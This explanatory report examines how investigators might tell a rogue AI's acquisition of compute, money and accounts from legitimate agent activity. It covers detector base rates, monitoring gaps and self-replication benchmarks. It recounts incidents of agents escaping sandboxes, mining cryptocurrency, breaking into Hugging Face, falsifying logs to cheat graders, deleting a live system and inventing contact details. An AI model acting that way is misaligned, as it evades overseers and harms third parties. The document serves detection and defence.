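# Distinguishing a rogue AI's resource acquisition from legitimate automated economic activity

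## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and other software to carry out a task in many steps. People and companies now let such agents rent servers, open accounts and make payments on their behalf. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of every person or organisation entitled to direct it, would need many of the same things, because a model runs only on processors and somebody has to pay for those. Both kinds of activity leave records with the same cloud companies, banks and payment services. Investigators have to find the few rogue systems in those records without getting more false alarms than they can check.

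In a hypothetical example, a company that rents out servers by the hour has two similar accounts. Each was opened with an email address and a prepaid card, rents four servers suited to running AI models, tops up its balance every few days and is active through nights and weekends. The first belongs to a small firm whose agent transcribes recordings, and the firm's owner has not logged in for a month. An AI system opened the second, earns the money that goes into it and runs on the rented servers, with no person responsible for it. The server company records payment, machine type, hours and traffic for both accounts, but it doesn't record whether anyone could tell the agent to stop and would answer for what it does, which is the difference between them.

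An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A legitimate agent has an identifiable principal and acts within the authority that principal gave it. An agent's footprint is the records it leaves by acquiring or using money, accounts or compute (computing power, here mostly rented processors that run or train AI models).

Round-the-clock activity is a poor way to tell the two accounts in the example apart, since both are always active. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) applies open-source intelligence methods to AI systems outside human control and lists twelve observable traces. It rates continuous activity at a non-human pace low in detection value, because such activity is easy to mimic. Banks have a similar problem. An agent that uses a customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer, according to American Banker's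 *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. One banker quoted there had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his.

### Four cases that share a name

News reports use "unauthorised" and "rogue" for several different situations. Asking who allowed each agent to act and who can stop it helps distinguish these situations.

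In the simplest case, both the user and the platform allow the agent. For example, a customer connects a budgeting agent to a bank account through a channel the bank offers for this purpose, and the agent reads the transactions. A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would write this arrangement into law. According to Fortune (2026), the user's permission for what the bill calls a "custodial user agent" must be open, recorded, limited and revocable, and the agent must generally log its actions for the user as they happen.

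The distinction is less clear when the user allows the agent and the platform does not. Amazon told Perplexity, which makes the AI-enabled browser Comet, that its AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Comet's agent shopped there anyway on its users' instructions, and Perplexity chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under US computer-crime law. In March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred the agent from the store, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The judges held that, on the evidence so far, the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to National Law Review's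 *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place in September. The ruling is narrow, and Amazon may still forbid agents in its terms of service. For detection, the case matters because it shows that an agent can be disguised and unwelcome on a platform while a known person directs everything it does. Such an agent counts as legitimate because it has a principal and stays within the authority that principal gave it.

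Most of what US banks reported in October 2026 seems to be of this kind. Customers had broken the banks' terms by giving their passwords to agents the banks had not vetted. The reporter who broke the story told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that the agents were largely following their users' instructions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the same distinction between agents that users had authorised and "true unauthorized/rogue agents". But a senior bank official said that banks struggle to determine whether activity in an account comes from an agent the customer authorised or from one that has gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

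An agent may also have a principal but exceed what the principal asked for. Some of the agents in the bank reports had phoned the bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left, and the agent moves funds from another account that the user never mentioned. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a case involving compute, in which an owner set an agent to scan a hobbyists' computer network in May 2026. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud business, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. No human approved the rental, and there was no spending limit. The bill for 24 hours came to $6,531.30,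 which Amazon later cut to $1,894, and the embarrassed owner asked strangers for donations. The story comes from a small trade site and serves only as an illustration. A sudden rental of oversized machines that no human approved is roughly what one might expect of a rogue AI, but this agent was carrying out a task its owner had set.

An agent that oversteps its instructions is hard to classify from outside because the platform never saw those instructions. Fortune gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt but not buy it, and buys it anyway. The companies involved have records of a valid login and a valid charge, but each can verify only its own part of the transaction, and nothing in the records connects the charge to the task.

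The fourth kind of agent is the rogue AI, which answers to nobody. A detector of rogue resource acquisition has to find this kind. The other three matter mainly because they set off false alarms.

Definitions of rogue AI usually include a motive. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), for instance, describes an AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. The definition based on control alone suits detection because banks and cloud companies have no record of an AI's goals. It also covers systems that never escaped. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that outlive their principals. Such an agent receives payments in its own wallet, spends the income on the compute and storage that keep it running, and may hold its cryptographic keys in sealed hardware that even the person who deployed it cannot open. If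 that person dies, the payments continue as before, so the agent's footprint need not change when it loses its principal.

Being financially self-supporting is therefore different from being rogue, though the two are easy to confuse. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a system "self-sovereign" if it can sustain its own operation without ongoing human participation. The paper describes four stages. In the first, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and compute. In the second, the agent's expected income covers its running costs. In the third, it copies itself to new servers faster than anyone takes the copies down. In the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods when conditions change. An agent partway through this progression can still have a principal. At the second stage, shutting down its server stops it, however much money it holds. *Crypto x AI, AI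 x Crypto* (2026) similarly notes that an agent with its own wallet can pay without a human approving each payment, but the operator can still switch off the machines.

A legitimate agent can look like a rogue AI. Users of the platform iLands have created about 80,000 active agents, each with a limited budget for its own running costs, and some of them email strangers to ask for paid work. The newmoney article *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that one agent, Pip, wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin in September 2026 that it had resources for about two and a half more months before it went dormant. Pip was linked to a user's account on a platform run by a company, PawLogic, but software that seeks income to stay switched on fits many people's picture of a rogue AI.

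An AI can also act without approval while buying nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls these agents rogue, because no human knew of or approved what they did, but not sovereign, because the model never left OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could have shut it down. The definition does not settle whether an agent is outside its developer's control when the developer merely has not noticed. The agents made no attempt to buy replacement compute, so a detector watching server rentals would have missed them.

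Agents run by fraudsters fit none of the four groups, because they have a principal but the principal hides. Bollinger and colleagues set such malicious use aside because the threat actor is human. The distinction is sound, but a cloud company looking at a false name and a prepaid card cannot easily apply it. Some alerts that turn out not to involve rogue AI will still be useful because they reveal crime.

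### Why look at acquisition at all

A rogue AI might be trying to copy itself, make money, run a fraud or pursue some aim that nobody has thought of, and a detector built for one of these plans would miss the others. But most sizeable plans need compute, and getting compute takes money or an account with a provider. Hyperdimensional stresses that large language models, unlike most software, are expensive to run, and regards the need to find and pay for compute as the only intrinsic limit on how far such agents can multiply. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* adds that cryptocurrency converts so readily into goods and services that being able to acquire it is virtually the same as being able to acquire resources in general. A single detector placed where agents acquire resources might therefore work against many plans, including unforeseen ones.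 Qu and colleagues accordingly suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in automated resource provisioning, among other preventive measures.

Acquisition also comes early. An agent has to rent a server before it can run a copy of itself there, and the server company can still refuse to rent it one.

The argument fits only one of the two threats that Bollinger and colleagues describe, a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer and gathers compute and money. The other threat is an agent that an institution has deployed with wide access to, say, military logistics, and that drifts away from what its operators intend. That agent already has everything it needs and buys nothing. The argument also has a gap for escaped agents, which might steal computing time with somebody else's credentials, so that the purchase appears under an honest customer's name.

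A more basic difficulty is that nearly every harmless plan needs compute, money and accounts too. Monitoring acquisition is attractive because nearly every harmful plan is thought to require it, but seeing someone acquire resources is almost no evidence of whether they are a rogue AI. Detection therefore depends on finer differences between the traces that rogue and legitimate activity leave, and on whether those differences are reliable enough to pick out rogue cases among far more numerous legitimate ones.

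### What one alert is worth

Suppose agents run 100 million accounts, and 100 of those accounts belong to rogue systems. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody knows the true ones. For simplicity, this example (the standard example from here on) counts every other account as legitimate, including those of overstepping agents and fraudsters. The base rate, which is the share of all monitored accounts that are rogue, is one in a million.

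Now suppose a very good detector. Its detection rate, the share of rogue accounts that it flags, is 99%. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts that it flags by mistake, is 0.1%. Run once over the whole population, it produces these counts:

| | Rogue | Legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 99.9 million |

The detector has missed only one rogue account, but an investigator who opens an alert at random will almost certainly be looking at an innocent customer. Of the roughly 100,100 flagged accounts, 99 are rogue, a precision of about 0.1%. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours.

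A detector that catches 99% of rogue accounts can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. The detection rate is the share of rogue accounts that are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged accounts that are rogue. Precision is low here because legitimate accounts outnumber rogue ones by a million to one, so even if the detector wrongly flags only one legitimate account in a thousand, those false flags far outnumber the rogue accounts it catches. If one account in a hundred were rogue, the same detector would have a precision of about 91%.

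Dividing the detector's detection rate by its false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of 990, meaning that an alert is 990 times as common among rogue accounts as among legitimate ones. This ratio measures how strongly an alert indicates that an account is rogue, regardless of how common rogue accounts are. In the example, an alert raises the chance that an account is rogue from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Although this is a large increase, the starting probability is so low that an alert would need a far higher ratio to be worth acting on by itself.

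Lowering the false-positive rate would improve precision more than raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would remove about 90,000 false alerts and raise precision to about 1%, which is still poor.

A real detector's error rates are harder to determine than those of the invented one. Bollinger and colleagues, writing in June 2026, acknowledge that they could not validate their framework against real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. Without confirmed cases, a detection rate cannot be measured directly. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because ordinary accounts are plentiful, but it changes as legitimate agents multiply. For example, the security company Sophos has a rule that flags a particular way of disguising commands in malicious scripts. The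 rule is more than five years old, and AI agents doing ordinary work now trigger it because they format their commands in much the same way. Sophos has already had to tighten it. In a population of 100 million accounts, each 0.1 percentage point that such changes add to the false-positive rate produces another 100,000 false alerts.

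## The traces left by acquiring compute, money and accounts

To keep running, an AI agent needs processors, a model, money, and accounts for buying things. Some agents rent processors and run a model on them. Others use a model through an inference provider, a company that runs AI models and sells access to their output. Acquiring each of these resources leaves a different kind of record.

### Rented processors

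A cloud company's records of a rented server cover payment, machine type, hours and traffic, but normally not what the customer runs on it.

A rogue AI that ran its own model would first have to get that model onto the server. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produced, which take up a lot of space. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had AI agents copy models from one machine to another, the largest of which was about 119 GB. They expect a self-copying system to cause large file transfers, unusual patterns of processor use, newly started model-serving software and network scanning. But they note that large model transfers and model servers are routine in machine learning. A start-up that installs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) could produce every sign on their list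 except the scanning. In some runs the agent downloaded the files from Hugging Face, as an ordinary developer would, instead of copying them from its own machine.

The size of a purchase is also weak evidence of a rogue AI. The smaller models in that study run on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or at most $48 a day. The most capable models need at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, according to a cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed. Air and colleagues price two high-end ones at $5 to $8 an hour, so eight to sixteen would cost between $480 and about $1,500 a day. The agent that scanned a hobbyists' network for its owner ran up a bill of more than four times the higher figure in a day.

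If an AI breaks into someone's server, the victim might notice a busy machine or a high bill, but people also get high bills when they forget to switch off a server.

### Access to a model

An agent that rents its model from an inference provider has very little to copy. *Personality self replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents built with OpenClaw, a free framework for running AI agents. About 50 KB of text files distinguish one such agent from another. Even with its notes and history, an agent is probably less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights, and uploading it takes about a second. A hosting company would therefore have no large transfer or expensive machine to notice. The post predicts that such an agent would look like "just another cloud-hosted web app".

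The inference provider has the fullest record. It can log the text that the agent sends and receives, the time of each request, the number of tokens (the word fragments that providers count to bill for text) and the account that pays. But according to Bollinger and colleagues, some providers let business customers turn off text logging, and customers can buy access under a pseudonym. A hosting company or network operator can see much less. It can tell that a server keeps contacting a provider's address, but encryption hides what the server sends. Many developers now generate this kind of traffic, so only an unusual scale or timing would stand out.

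Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce upwards of 5 million output tokens a day, or about 58 per second, at a cost of about $75. A year of this would cost only about $27,000, roughly what a full-time job at $13 an hour pays. The network-scanning agent cost 87 times as much per day. In the standard example of 100 million accounts, if even 1% of the legitimate accounts bought this much output, about a million of them would have the same bill as the 100 rogue systems.

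The $75 excludes what providers charge for the text a model reads, so the real bill would be higher, and it would change with prices. But it would probably have to be many times higher to look odd on a small software firm's account.

### Money

A bank records who holds each account and the payee, amount and time of each payment. A card network records which merchant charged which card, but usually not what the customer bought. A payment for a server therefore looks the same whether a person, a legitimate agent or a rogue AI uses it.

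Most public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, let anyone read the amount, time, sending address and receiving address of every transfer. They don't show who controls an address, or whether the controller is a person or a program. Bollinger and colleagues list wallet activity that doesn't fit known human patterns as a possible indicator of an escaped AI, but automated trading programs have produced such activity for years. One of their interviewees, who suggested that agents might use blockchains for payments, warned that analysts could overestimate how much these records show about a specific agent.

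Income leaves records as well. *Personality self replicators* mentions experiments with agents that try to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, newly issued crypto tokens and job applications. Many attempts fail and some succeed, though the author finds it very hard to tell real successes from hype. A freelance platform that pays such an agent records the job and the payout, as it would for any freelancer. Scams leave more evidence because victims complain, but a complaint would send investigators looking for a human fraudster.

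Researchers know less about the financial traces than about the others. Bollinger and colleagues found little literature on what agents can do with money, and they call for research into the records that different ways of getting compute would leave. Nobody has yet shown that a rogue AI's payments would differ consistently from other automated payments.

### Accounts and identities

When someone opens an online account, the platform typically keeps their name, email address, perhaps a phone number, and the IP address and device they signed up from. Banks also verify a customer's identity before providing a service, which is called a know-your-customer check. Many other online services ask only for an email address and a card.

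Legitimate agents fill in the same forms for their owners as a rogue AI would for itself. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that an agent working on its owner's computer leaves the same traces as the owner.

Legitimate agents can also supply false details. Bollinger and colleagues describe CRUX, a 2026 project in which researchers from Princeton University, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent did this for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, it reorganised its own work without prompting and cut its running costs to a tenth. In a separate instance, it made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and they found out only when they read the logs afterwards. Although it economised and gave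 false contact details, as one might expect of a rogue AI, this agent was working for the people who had asked for the app.

### Who can see the traces

Suppose an agent rents its server from one company and its model from another, and pays both with a bank card. The server company has a record of a small machine that often contacts a model provider, the model provider has the text of those exchanges, and the bank has a record of two monthly charges. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, expect this kind of division to become a general problem, because no single point of observation will provide enough data to detect agents reliably if they keep spreading their actions over several models, vendors and platforms.

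Bollinger and colleagues asked what someone outside these companies could observe. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners. The interviewees, who were promised anonymity, included AI security engineers, people who deploy advanced models, cybersecurity staff and open-source investigators. The researchers then rated twelve traces for feasibility (how practical the trace is to monitor) and detection value (how informative it would be).

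| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts, shared by users, of an AI that pursues its own goals, disobeys or manipulates | High | High |
| Output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide the real extent of a system's activity | Medium | High |
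| Unexpected outside connections, or copying to other machines | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys and signs of unapproved AI tools | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security of AI vendors and their supply chains | Medium | Medium |
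| Statistical fingerprints of infrastructure that agents set up | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

The ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates or false-positive rates. Even taken at face value, they suggest that resource acquisition is hard to monitor. The two traces rated high on both feasibility and value come from what an AI system writes or produces. Unexpected connections and copying are closer to acquisition, but they are hard to monitor unless regulators can obtain the data, and the table has no separate row for payments.

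Feasibility is low largely because access is limited. The paper divides sources into three levels of access. Anyone can read open sources, such as public code and incident databases. Semi-open sources require access to a platform or a network. Closed sources, such as a provider's internal logs, contain the most detail but require inside access, legal process or physical presence at the machine. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

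How much an outsider can see also depends on how somebody has set the agent up, and Bollinger and colleagues compare four configurations:

- A company runs the agent in its own cloud environment. Outsiders see almost nothing unless something leaks, for example through a badly configured dashboard.
- A software vendor builds the agent into a product. The vendor can compare the agent's behaviour across all its clients, while each client gets a filtered view of its own activity.
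- The agent runs on the user's machine but sends its reasoning to an inference provider. Its connections to the provider are visible on the network.
- The agent and its model both run on local hardware. Outside traces are close to zero.

Even where the data is available, the interviewees doubted that investigators would recognise a rogue system in it. They thought its use of compute would be hard to distinguish from the large amount of legitimate automated traffic on cloud networks. One security engineer described years of attempts to automatically flag abnormal server and browser behaviour and said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats worked better.

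Such signatures don't yet exist for rogue AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that knowledge of the signatures and behaviour of attacking agents is "almost entirely lacking". They expect signatures to be harder to establish than for conventional attacks, and to go out of date sooner, because agents can vary their methods and write new code as they go. They also warn that attacking agents may blend in with the legitimate agent tools that now run on company networks. They write about cyberattacks, a narrower subject than resource acquisition, but investigators have studied cyberattacks for far longer, so signatures are unlikely to be better understood for purchases. Security teams also don't routinely collect the missing evidence. A practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that they don't record whether an attack involved AI, since it makes no difference to stopping it.

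Other interviewees were more hopeful. A machine learning engineer suggested that agents may favour certain domain names or cloud companies, or leave oddities such as misplaced emojis in system health checks, and that analysts could build a library of these fingerprints. A fingerprint might well show that an AI agent, not a person, had set up a server. But legitimate agents built on the same models would presumably leave the same oddities, so it would not show whether anyone was in charge of the agent. Another suggestion was that a rogue agent that had broken into a machine would repair the flaw it had used, to keep later intruders out. Bollinger and colleagues consider this unlike anything human attackers do, but that seems too strong, because criminal hackers sometimes do the same.

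### How well AI systems can acquire resources

These traces matter mainly if AI systems can open accounts and buy compute. In April 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for such skills. Its 20 families of tasks cover getting money and compute, obtaining a model's weights, copying them to a new machine and persisting there. The tasks include passing a know-your-customer check and buying compute from a cloud company. Air and colleagues report that the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families.

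According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of 11 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining compute and money and struggled more with copying themselves to a machine and keeping access to it. If the same pattern holds outside the laboratory, AI systems will be able to open accounts and rent servers before they can sustain themselves on those servers, and their failed attempts would also leave records.

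The AI Security Institute's tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and the institute judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to unprompted. Results were similar on *SOCK* (2025), a five-task benchmark. According to Bollinger and colleagues' summary, models succeeded at the lower levels of difficulty, which included starting servers with cloud companies and copying out weights that had only simple protection.

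RepliBench scores each step separately. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, tested a whole sequence in which an agent had to break into a server instead of buying access to one, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in only 6%. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 15%.

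Both of these models copied an open-weight model rather than themselves, because neither had access to its own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, did copy itself. It also succeeded 33% of the time, and in one demonstration it spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one easy flaw, none of the defences a real company would use, and processors suited to running a model, and the researchers told the agent where the target was. They think finding suitable machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle in practice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI systems can install a working copy than that they could find a place to put it. If they did find a place, there would be no purchase to detect and little time to react. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of 10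 days to notice an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite.

### When there is no outside footprint

A rogue AI may not need to acquire anything from outside. If it stays on its developer's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, it uses processors the developer already pays for. Bollinger and colleagues imagine an agent inside an AI company that obtains extra compute by submitting requests that look legitimate. Only the company's internal logs would show this. If the company rents its data centres, the cloud business that owns them would see at most a slightly larger bill for one of its biggest customers.

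An AI that runs on hardware already under its control doesn't pay a provider, and no provider logs its activity. If it deals with people over the internet, their reports may be the only record outsiders have. Several of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees were not very worried about this case. A software engineer described models that run on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push capable AI further towards the big cloud companies. Air and colleagues' results count against this view, at least on one narrow task, where Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on a data-centre processor, but consider it small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card.

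People may also hand over what a rogue AI needs. *Personality self replicators* gives the examples of a user who has left an agent with a credit card number or a logged-in payment account, hosting companies that offer small servers for free, and donations. It also mentions a young entrepreneur who would like to create and release self-copying agents, so some people might help on purpose. In most of these cases a cloud company or bank has a record, but it shows a real customer paying for a server. A know-your-customer check would find nothing wrong, because it verifies the customer's identity, not whether the customer still controls the agent.

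## How unauthorised agent activity has been noticed so far

Most of the traces described above are predictions. In a few cases, however, AI agents have taken computing power, accounts or data without permission, and the companies involved have published how they found out. We can use these reports to check what revealed the activity, who noticed it, how long that took and whether unusual spending played any part.

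### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is an AI model from Alibaba that carries out tasks by writing and running code. It was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for success. During this training, ROME worked in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME's training, reports that the agent nevertheless used some of the graphics processors set aside for training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a method that can get around a firewall's limits on incoming traffic. None of its tasks called for the mining or the connection.

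Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations by the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The training results had given no warning. The team assumed that it had misconfigured something or that an outsider had broken in, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alerts' timestamps with the training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

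Mining turns compute into money, so this case is closer than the others to the resource acquisition a detector would look for. *Let It Flow* mentions higher operating costs as a consequence of the mining, but they were not what revealed it. One possible reason is that the load on training machines varies anyway. The paper explains elsewhere that many processors can stand partly idle while the slowest tasks in a batch finish, so some extra work on them might not have looked odd.

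The paper does not report how much the agent mined, where the proceeds went or how long the mining had gone on before it was noticed. It describes the mining as a side effect of training the agent to use tools. The incident is therefore poor evidence that the model was trying to fund itself, and its detection delay cannot be compared with those of other cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left a much fuller record. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in sandboxes that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents left one another messages on a shared server that supplied their software packages, then exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning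 and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

The agents acquired resources without buying them. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They stored files in a stranger's account at another company and ran commands inside a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. Eventually they ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face.

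OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. An agent left the first message on the board on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. That same evening, agents used exposed credentials to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service that could send requests to other websites. About an hour after they first wrote to the platform, they set up another relay under a second account. A rogue AI would have to do something similar to get hosting for itself. Hugging Face's records would presumably have shown only two existing users who had each created a small web application.

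On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the shared server. A monitoring tool detected network scanning the next day. Staff traced it to the security tests, found the message board and advised that the tests could continue. By late on 4 July, the agents were so active that the server stopped working. OpenAI discovered their administrator access only while investigating the outage. It rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again within about a day.

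Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Failing to act seems to have been the larger problem, since staff had seen forbidden activity in May and again in June. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although responders had come across the message board more than a week earlier.

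Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses AI to sort through its security records, and a combination of warnings exposed the break-in. The disclosure gives no exact time of detection, but on Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, in which the last attacker action dates from Monday 13 July. The agents had first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July, so the company probably detected them about two days after that. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a warning may have gone unanswered over the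 weekend.

Hugging Face could tell from the attacker's behaviour that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it ran on or who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack through a separate event. On 19 July, agents took over more machines inside OpenAI, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests about identities and access rights. Nobody connected this with Hugging Face at first. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The name of OpenAI's package server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face already knew that agents had broken in, but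 the two companies had to compare records to establish that these were the same agents that had misbehaved at OpenAI.

| What the agents did | Signal | Who saw it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME mined cryptocurrency and contacted outside machines | Security violations | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the training team | Not reported |
| OpenAI's agents left messages and got onto the internet, May 2026 | Forbidden activity | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks after the first message |
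| They gained administrator access to the package server, 26 June | Network scanning | A monitoring tool, then OpenAI's responders | About a day, but the tests continued |
| They kept that administrator access | Server outage | OpenAI's responders | Nine days |
| They broke into Hugging Face, 11 July | A combination of security warnings | Hugging Face | Probably about two days |
| They broke into Hugging Face, as seen from OpenAI | Unusual identity requests, then matching credentials | OpenAI | Nine days |

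Most of these delays are known only from OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account of how it detected the attack. Hugging Face's own detection is better supported, because the company announced the attack before OpenAI knew that OpenAI was involved.

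Delays can also be much longer. An agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only in August.

### What gave the agents away

Most of the signals in the table were actions that a security rule forbade or a security tool was set to detect, such as scanning the network or contacting outside machines. None was unusual spending. Hugging Face found the attack on its systems in its own security records. Logs were more useful for explaining alerts than for raising them. The ROME team needed its training logs to find out that the agent was responsible, and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs after discovering the break-in.

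The July outage comes closest to an economic signal because heavy use of a resource caused it. Bollinger and colleagues describe another outage, from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which put a service out of action for 13 hours. But both outages are signs of damage, and an agent that rented a server and used it quietly would cause none. Cost was prominent in the earlier case of the network-scanning agent, but that agent was working for its owner.

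Broken rules are useful signals because someone has decided in advance what a particular machine may do. A training server is not supposed to mine cryptocurrency, so mining on one is suspicious whatever the motive. A cloud company has no comparable rule for an ordinary customer, who may rent a server, run almost any lawful program on it and contact any address. A rogue AI that paid with a valid card and broke no rules would therefore produce none of the signals in the table.

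Even the clear signals were easy to misread. The ROME team suspected its own settings or an outside attacker. OpenAI's staff traced the network scanning to its agents in June and let the tests continue, perhaps because scanning is expected in a test of hacking skills. These investigators worked inside the organisations that ran the agents and could look up what the agents were supposed to be doing, whereas a bank or a cloud company would have less information.

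OpenAI has extended a system in which AI monitors read the reasoning its models write while they work. It reports that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI applied the system to an attack it already knew about and gives no false-positive rate. That rate matters because staff are now expected to pause the activity concerned whenever they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

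A developer can also use an agent's task, which outsiders do not see, to narrow the search. In OpenAI's security test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking the agents assigned to unsolved tasks first would have found most of this activity by examining about a fifth of the test.

Agents can sometimes falsify logs too. The agents in the Hugging Face attack believed that an automated scorer would read records of their actions, and many looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps other logs that the agents could not reach. Either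 way, investigators should prefer records that the agent cannot write to, which normally include an outside company's payment and traffic records.

### Cases that nobody noticed

The absence of economic signals could mean that unauthorised agents rarely spend money in unusual ways, or that nobody catches the ones that do. Known cases are a selected sample, because a case becomes known only if someone notices it, works out that an AI system was responsible and makes it public.

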